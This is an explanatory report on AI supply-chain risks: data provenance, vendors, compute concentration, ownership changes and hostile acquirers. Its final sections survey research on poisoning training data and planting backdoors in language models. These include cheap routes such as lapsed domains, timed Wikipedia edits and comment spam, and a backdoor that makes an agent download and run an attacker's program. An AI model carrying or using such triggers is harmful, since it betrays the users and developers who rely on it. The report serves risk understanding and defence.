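# AI supply-chain risks: training data, workforce, providers and changes of company ownership

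## What an AI developer depends on and how those dependencies fail

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that provide data, labour, software, chips, computing power, capital and models for building and running artificial intelligence. Few companies make an AI system from start to finish. A developer typically gathers text from the web, buys more from specialist firms, rents computers from cloud companies and sells access to the finished model to businesses, which build products on it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attributes this arrangement to specialisation, which makes each organisation more efficient at its own part but dependent on the others.

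Cen and colleagues call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives the inputs is downstream. A chip manufacturer is upstream of a cloud company, which is upstream of the developer that rents its machines. The terms are relative, and two companies can each be upstream of the other. For example, Amazon rents computers to the AI company Anthropic and also uses Anthropic's models. Loops like this are common enough that "network" describes the structure better than "chain", though "chain" is still the usual term.

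### From raw text to a trained model

Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is a convenient example because it published a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and a prospectus must disclose a good deal about suppliers. Its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of writing.

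Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, describes the training material as a mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives more detail about a sibling model, Claude Opus 5, which followed six weeks later. It puts the total for Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and more than a billion images. Some of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code, datasets and models. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected further pages. Rights holders licensed some datasets to the company, and other third parties, whom Anthropic does not name, supplied private ones. The rest consisted of printed texts, conversations from users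 who had agreed to this use, and synthetic data from other models.

How much anyone can learn about such a mixture depends on its provenance, which is the record of where data or a model came from, who changed it and on what terms others may use it. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, explain the idea with processed food. A packet carries a manufacturer's name and a batch number. If the food is contaminated, the manufacturer can trace the ingredient to its supplier, and the supplier can warn every other factory that received the same batch. Shops then remove only the affected products. This works because every firm in the chain keeps records of its own suppliers.

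The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed 80 of these summaries and reported vague and missing information. AIAL's assessment *Claude Opus 5* notes that Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic describes individually. A customer could not learn from the summary which private collections were used to train the model.

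A model trained only on raw text is not a useful assistant, so after this first and longest phase, developers train it further on human judgements. Anthropic hires people for this through data vendors, companies that recruit workers to write, label or grade training material. The workers choose the better of two answers, check responses for safety and try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Surge AI has done this work for Anthropic. Other well-known vendors include Scale AI and Mercor.

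Training runs on software libraries that the developer downloads rather than writes, such as PyTorch, and each library relies on others. It also runs on specialised chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. Sheh and Geappen, drawing on earlier economic research, see few alternatives to Nvidia because so much AI software is built on its programming platform, CUDA. Nvidia relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A supplier that many others need and cannot quickly replace is called a chokepoint. If it stops, its customers have to stop at the same time, which is called a correlated failure.

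Anthropic rents most of its computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers, and also describes a series of deals for Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX. Amazon and Google also supply their own chips, Trainium and TPUs, and AMD is a fourth source of chips. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across the cloud companies, partly to avoid depending too heavily on any of them. It has also begun leasing data centres directly, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. This reduces its dependence on the cloud companies but shifts some of that dependence to the new partners, which will secure the land and electricity and manage the buildings.

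Even the list of suppliers is hard to establish from outside. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator that year. Only four of the eighteen relationships described in these documents appeared by name in both sets. For instance, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

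All this data, labour and machinery is used to produce a set of numbers called the model's weights. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, describes them as parameters that specify how the model represents connections between pieces of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model or train it further without the original data, the vendors or the developer's consent.

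### From the weights to a customer's product

Anthropic had outsiders test the model before release and used the results in deciding whether to launch it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, examined the model's ability to automate AI research. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills and safeguards, Andon Labs tested its behaviour, and a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte looked at biological weapons. Some of the tests used versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what it can do, so Anthropic relies on the testers' discretion as well as their judgement.

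Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, for general use, adds classifiers, which are separate programs that look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead. A business that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal by default, unless its engineers have arranged a substitute. Anyone building a product on the model has to plan for requests it won't answer.

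Customers can buy access to Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic or from a hosting company. Opper's catalogue entry, *Claude Fable 5*, lists three providers, including Microsoft's Azure, each with its own terms on how long it keeps customers' data. A customer's risks also depend on how it uses AI. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre points out in *AI Supply Chain* that an organisation training models on its own premises faces quite different risks from one that hosts a ready-made model or rents access to someone else's.

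An AI developer also depends on its customers. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers who pay by use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, however, must pay much of what it has committed to spend on future computing regardless of how much its customers use. Forlini puts those commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn, who also counts chip leases, puts them at as much as $750 billion.

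### Why a model is harder to check than ordinary software

Engineers can list the parts of an ordinary program. When a library turns out to have a flaw, they find the products that contain it, replace it with a corrected version and send out an update. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, makes this search quick.

During training, a computer repeatedly gives the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment changes weights that many other documents have also shaped, so the model does not store its training documents separately, and nobody can read a list of sources from the weights. A model will sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but a failure to reproduce it proves very little.

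Removing a dataset's influence from a trained model is harder still, because there is no file to delete. To be sure the influence is gone, a developer usually has to retrain the model without that dataset and pay for the computing again. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material, but it remains difficult to show that the influence is gone and not just suppressed.

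Sheh and Geappen argue that risks from different suppliers can combine in an AI system in ways that are hard to deduce, whereas in ordinary systems they may simply add up. They give the example of a tool that summarises meetings. If it inserts an invented test result into the record of a medical appointment, the cause might be an outdated textbook in the training data, later specialised training, a document the tool retrieved, a safeguard unsuited to medicine, or several of these together.

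Sherman warns against treating all these problems as new. He divides the data side of the chain into seven components, from training data and weights to the interfaces that connect customers' software to a model, and finds that established measures such as encryption, access controls and monitoring already deal with many of the risks. Data poisoning and backdoors stand out as exceptions. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Encryption protects a stored dataset from people who want to read or alter it, but it doesn't help if a web page was already malicious when the crawler copied it.

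### Four ways a dependency fails

The simplest failure is that a supplier stops supplying, by choice or under compulsion. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Contracts can also allow a supplier to withdraw. SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel, according to the SpaceX prospectus cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

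Corruption means that an input arrives but something is wrong with it. GCSCC reports that attackers have distributed malicious models through Hugging Face and tampered with software that PyTorch depends on. In a leak, information leaves the developer's control. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a Google Drive folder, open to anyone, containing a spreadsheet, reportedly Surge AI's, that listed which sites workers should use when improving Claude's answers.

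A change of control is a transfer of the power to direct a company, whether by purchase, merger, share votes or state action. In 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, bought a large stake in Scale AI, a data vendor that also worked for Meta's rivals. Deliveries may continue after such a deal, but the deal changes who can read customers' instructions and who decides whether to keep serving them. This often matters because it makes a leak or a withdrawal of service more likely.

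Developers tend to notice a withdrawal at once, but corruption and leaks can go undetected for months. A precaution against one failure may also make another more likely. For example, running a model on several cloud companies' servers protects against losing any one company, but it also puts the weights in more places where someone could steal them.

### Dependence on people

An AI developer depends on two groups of workers. The first is the many contract workers whom data vendors recruit, often for short tasks, and who see instructions that reveal what the developer is trying to improve. The second is the developer's own key staff, the researchers, engineers and executives whose knowledge is not written down where a successor could find it.

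Losing key staff can change who controls a company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this as leaving the founders largely in charge until enough of them have left, when the trust takes over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business.

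AI developers now also depend on their own earlier models for some of the work that people used to do. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, and that misaligned behaviour by those models could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later ones.

### Who counts as a hostile party

A hostile party is an acquirer whose aims conflict with the developer's safety commitments, its customers or its home state. Acquirers here include buyers of shares, thieves who copy the weights and governments that take control by law. An acquirer can be hostile without doing anything illegal.

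The most familiar risk comes from competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns that they could put their own computing needs first or learn about its plans from how it uses their services. Their formal power is limited for now, as strategic business partners are the main holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares. A competitor that bought a controlling stake would also have voting power.

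A foreign state might obtain a model's capabilities without buying the company that developed it. Anthropic judged that if a highly sophisticated state made a determined attempt, it would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

A developer's home government can also be a hostile party. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic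 has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks the company faces.

The last kind is an owner who rejects the developer's safety commitments. This could be a domestic investor who paid a fair price and broke no law. The new owner would inherit the weights, the computing contracts and the customers. In the case of Claude Fable 5, it could remove the main protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity without retraining the model, just by switching off the classifiers, because the restricted and unrestricted versions share the same weights.

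## How concentrated the supply chain is: a 2026 map

The damage from a failed supplier depends largely on how many others could take its place. To see where the AI industry has few alternatives, Cen and colleagues mapped which organisations supply, fund, own and work with one another. Each entry in their published data links to its source document, so outsiders can check it.

### Building the map from public documents

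The work began with 36 providers of large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek. For each provider, a program searched Google for news of partnerships, investments, acquisitions and licences, one month at a time, from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches yielded over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and listed the pairs of organisations that had a relationship. It then labelled each relationship with a type (such as investment or supply), a direction, a status and up to three topics.

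Cen and colleagues cleaned the raw list by merging different names for the same company, so that DeepMind counts as Google. They removed individual people, relationships that had ended or were only competitive, and organisations with fewer than three entries. They counted each kind of relationship between two organisations once for each month in which it was reported, however many documents reported it that month. The resulting network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

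### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here 3.3. US competition authorities multiply the index by 10,000 and generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, or 0.18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

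Cen and colleagues measured concentration by shares of links rather than shares of sales. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every company has the same number of links and 1 if a single company has them all. The figures below cover established relationships between companies.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Gini coefficient | Share of links held by the top tenth |
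|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 | 0.835 | 80.0% |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 0.881 | 85.5% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 0.873 | 84.6% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 0.764 | 71.1% |

Compute is the most concentrated of the three layers on every measure, and data the least. Even compute is far below 0.18, although many developers depend on Nvidia and TSMC, partly because of how the index is calculated. The 740 companies in the compute row include buyers as well as sellers, and each link appears to count towards the shares of both. On that basis, a chipmaker with 100 customers and no rivals would have half the total and each customer 0.5%. The index would be about 0.25, equivalent to four equal companies, even though the customers have only one supplier. The figures are useful for comparing layers, but the 0.18 threshold doesn't apply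 to them.

Concentration looks much higher when measured by revenue. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TrendForce, the source of that figure, put Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Squaring and adding the shares of the ten largest firms gives an HHI of about 0.54, which is equivalent to 1.9 equal suppliers and ten times the link-based HHI for compute. The comparison is rough, because these firms also make chips for phones and cars, while the compute layer includes cloud companies. But Cen and colleagues also expect revenue shares to show more concentration than links do.

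They also conclude that concentration is rising. Between December 2022 and June 2026 the number of companies grew, and the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share rose after falling in the first year. However, the equivalent number of equal companies rose too, which means *less* concentration by the HHI. Both results can be right. Suppose a market has two companies with 50% each, and later has four with 24% each and four with 1% each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.46 because the companies are less equal in size, but the equivalent number of equal companies rises from 2 to 4.3. The second market is safer for a customer worried about losing its main supplier. The trend in the map may therefore reflect many small newcomers rather than growing dominance by the largest companies.

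### Why TSMC ranks furthest upstream

Google has the most links of any organisation, with 1,345 across the main types of relationship. Nvidia has 1,163 and Microsoft 1,031. TSMC is not in the top fifteen by number of links, but it ranks as the furthest upstream.

That ranking uses a method called SpringRank. *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (De Bacco, Larremore and Moore, 2017) tested it on animal hierarchies, university hiring and sports results, among other data. SpringRank treats each link as a spring that is at rest when the supplier is exactly one step above the customer. If the supplier is at position *s*₁ and the customer at *s*₂, the energy in the spring is ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂ − 1)². The method finds the positions that minimize the total energy.

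If a chipmaker supplies a cloud company, which in turn supplies a model developer, their best positions are 1, 0 and −1. The cloud company has the most links but ends up in the middle because one spring pulls it down and the other pushes it up. The same applies to Google, which sells computing power and models but also buys from many suppliers. TSMC appears mostly as a seller and scores 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq at 1.41 and the data-centre company Crusoe at 1.25. US federal agencies, which mostly buy, score −0.70.

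A company can be far upstream without being indispensable. The top six include GMI Cloud and IREN, two companies that rent out computing power and are much smaller than Nvidia, but not Nvidia itself. The choice of seeds may also have raised TSMC's position. None of the top six was a seed, so the searches probably found them mainly through their customers. A search for OpenAI's deals is unlikely to find ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced lithography machines, and each such missing supplier leaves TSMC higher than it should be.

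### Communities and possible chokepoints

Cen and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to see how far a failure might spread. It sorts organisations into communities with many links inside each one and fewer between them. OpenAI and Microsoft share a community with AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Anthropic is grouped with Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and US federal agencies, and another community includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. These groupings are loose, as about 55% of links run between communities. Investment links form more distinct clusters, probably because the same investors back the same companies repeatedly.

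An organisation with many neighbours outside its own community might be a chokepoint, because its failure would affect several groups at once. Google has 574 such neighbours, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. Within compute, Nvidia has the most, at 165, more than three times as many as its competitor AMD.

TSMC is only eighth in compute, with 27, behind Microsoft and Google with 46 each. This ranking exposes a serious weakness in the measure, because TSMC's relatively few direct customers include Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry. A better test would be to remove a company from the network and check whether its customers could get the same thing elsewhere in time. TSMC's customers would probably struggle to do so. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines were fully booked because of demand for AI chips, and that its revenue was about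 $40 billion for the quarter, against $3.3 billion for Samsung's contract business. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC has become increasingly explicit about its bargaining power.

Counting customers of customers doesn't solve the problem either. Counting only supply links, Google reaches 1,019 organisations within two steps, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017, although Google has more than twice as many direct links as Amazon. The large companies supply one another, so starting from any of them leads to much the same set of customers. The two-step count measures how many organisations a failure could affect, but some of them will have a second supplier and barely notice.

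### How far to trust the links

The strongest reason for caution is that all fifteen organisations with the most links were seeds. The program searched for "OpenAI" and "partnership" every month for four years, so it would find many of OpenAI's partnerships, but it never ran the same search for TSMC or Surge AI. The fifteen are important companies, and some would surely lead any such list. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards seeds and hope to add more of them.

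Link counts also reflect publicity. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, at least 134 links in total. Links aren't weighted by size, so Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts for as much in a given month as Oracle's part in a $270 million funding round for Cohere. Links also don't show how hard it would be for a new supplier to enter the market. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a policy brief based on a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects among the forces that shape these markets. A chip factory can be nearly impossible to replace because of its cost, even if few press releases mention it.

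Private deals are missing, and customers often disclose little about their suppliers, even in formal documents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that only 29.2% of the 2025 annual reports that mentioned AI named a vendor. Microsoft was named most often, in 98 reports. Another 65 reports mentioned an outside provider without identifying it.

Cen and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 links in the map with the original documents. In 45 cases the title, both names, the type of relationship and its status were all correct. One link had the wrong status, and the reviewers could not verify the other four because the page had disappeared or changed, or was in Russian. This is a good result, but the reviewers did not check the direction of the links, which the upstream ranking depends on, or their topics, which the figures for compute, data and models depend on.

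Checking a sample of the links that the program found also can't show how many it missed. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, which maps the semiconductor industry in a similar way, using companies' websites. When their model reported that a page described a business relationship, it was right 88% of the time, but it missed 30% of the pages that described one. Among companies that appeared in both their map and a commercial database, the map had 1,692 supply links and the database had 3,031, with only 380 in common. Cen and colleagues used a newer model, which may miss fewer relationships, but it still can't find those that its documents don't mention.

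### Whether data is the safest layer

Data is the least concentrated of the three layers, but the figure is weak evidence that it is the safest. The companies with the most links under the data topic are Google, Snowflake, OpenAI, Microsoft and Databricks. Snowflake and Databricks mainly sell software that businesses use to store and analyse their own records, and both were seeds, whereas no data vendor was. Some of the links are also doubtful. One that the language model assigned to the data layer runs from Meta to the news site TechCrunch, because Meta had told the site more about how it trains on users' images. Another runs from Google to the AI company Inflection, because people can log in to Inflection with a Google account.

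Even an accurate figure would mostly measure the risk that a supplier withdraws, and only if other suppliers offer an equivalent. Training data often has no exact equivalent. Reddit licenses its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI, and both agreements will expire in 2027, according to a press report that Cen and colleagues collected. A developer that lost access could buy other text, but it would not get new Reddit threads.

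Low concentration does little to prevent corruption and may make it harder to prevent. A developer that draws on hundreds of sources has to check all of them, because an attacker needs to get bad material into only one. Leaks don't require a dominant supplier either, since a vendor with a modest market share can hold confidential instructions from several competing developers. Data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor have worked for several competitors at once.

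## Experiments on poisoned training data

To poison a model, an outsider has to get material into its training data, and that material has to change what the model does. For years, most researchers assumed the first step was possible and studied the second. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get material into the large public datasets that developers were using at the time.

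### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, and may do so months or years after the publisher visited the sites. If a site's owner stops paying for the domain name in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, and the dataset will still pair that picture with the original caption.

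Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and calculated that control of at least 0.01% of the images in each would have cost less than $60 a year. Even the brand-new COYO-700M was vulnerable, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some of its domains had lapsed before its release. To see whether people still downloaded from lapsed addresses, the researchers bought some of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025%, which made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack for real.

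Datasets that copy editable sites can also be poisoned by edits made just before a copy is taken. Wikipedia asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the bad version permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an outsider could have used it to get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison. These figures don't account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, which would make such a large attack unlikely. The researchers proposed holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A delay of one day would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for five minutes.

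Cryptographic hashes can protect datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The publisher stores a hash next to each address, and the user's software recalculates it after downloading the image and discards the image if the two don't match. The publishers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added an automatic check to the most popular download tool.

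A hash check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would lose the other 1.8 million. A matching hash shows only that a file is the one the publisher saw, so it gives no protection if the file was malicious from the start. Hashes are also little use for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with.

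### Comments on other people's websites

An outsider doesn't need to own a website to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They broke the problem into three stages:

- Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section.
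- In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text of the page.
- Filters that remove repetitive, non-English or low-quality pages let through 5.5% of what remained.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset would require trying to poison about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

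The estimate could be too high. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, so they could not count the comments that spam protection would have blocked. They also tested only one set of filters, and frontier developers may use stricter ones. Using the same method, they ruled out advertising as another route because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

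The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. Some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

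The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This does little harm, but researchers can measure it in a model that has completed only the first phase of training. Souly and colleagues took 300 pieces of text, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and equals exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*) if the model gives the tokens of the text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. A text in which every token had a probability of 1/50 would score 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

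The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was as vulnerable as the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. The table shows this share for each model size, along with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the data, a share that attackers were assumed to be able to control in earlier experiments.

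| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage, enlarging the dataset does not protect developers, because the attacker needs no more poison than before. A larger dataset may even be easier to attack, since it draws on more websites. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poison. In a hypothetical dataset of 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be about 6 million documents. It is unknown whether 250 would still be enough at that size, as the largest dataset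 in the experiment was nearly forty times smaller.

In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the dataset at all, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could be sure of getting one page in could make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. Based on the curve they fitted to the results, an attacker would need only about three more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 examples as with one of 1,000. In another test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make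 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German when triggered at least 80% of the time, almost regardless of dataset size. One contract worker could write that many, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could infiltrate the contractors.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Models go through further training after the first phase before customers use them, and this may remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. They also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to train against, unlike a developer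 facing a real attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor in a more realistic sequence of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose when the trigger appeared.

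The backdoor survived. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once, so the 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent usually issued the command. If an agent had an 8% chance of issuing it on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances. The other kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

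The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the weaker trigger, training one model at each level. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. It never issued the command without the trigger, so the backdoor was still present, but one noisy run per level is not enough to establish how many documents a harmful backdoor needs.

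Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of a planted preference from larger models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a competitor, for instance Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of poisoned data, the first phase of training shifted the models' preferences by 18 to 21 percentage points. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model.

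The two studies planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, and either difference could explain the opposite trends. Writing the poisoned documents in another style, at the same dose, also cut Hu and colleagues' success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but this is a guess, because the trend reversed between studies of such small models.

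No one has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful backdoor in a frontier model and that the backdoor survives the model's full training, which is the result that would worry a frontier developer most. In one experiment, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the models were tested before any later training. In the other, a harmful backdoor survived later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, but it was reliable only with a much larger dose. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they leave open whether poisoning could teach a model something subtler, such as adding a different security flaw to each program it writes.

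A company that builds on someone else's model by downloading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, also inherits whatever the previous owners trained into it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security researchers, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

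In all these experiments, a careful enough reader could in principle have found the poisoned data. In 2025, researchers including Alex Cloud of Anthropic and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI described what they called subliminal learning, in which reading the data would not help. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Researchers first give a model, called the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait. They train a second model, the student, on the filtered output. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often names the cat. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that answered with a pun on purring. Harmful traits can pass in the same way. The journalist Owen Hughes reports that models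 picked up violent tendencies from data with no reference to violence.

The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student share a base model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in a particular direction. On this account, the instruction to love cats acts like a steering vector inside the teacher, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's output acquires the same push. In a model with different weights, the same vector would probably push behaviour in a different direction.

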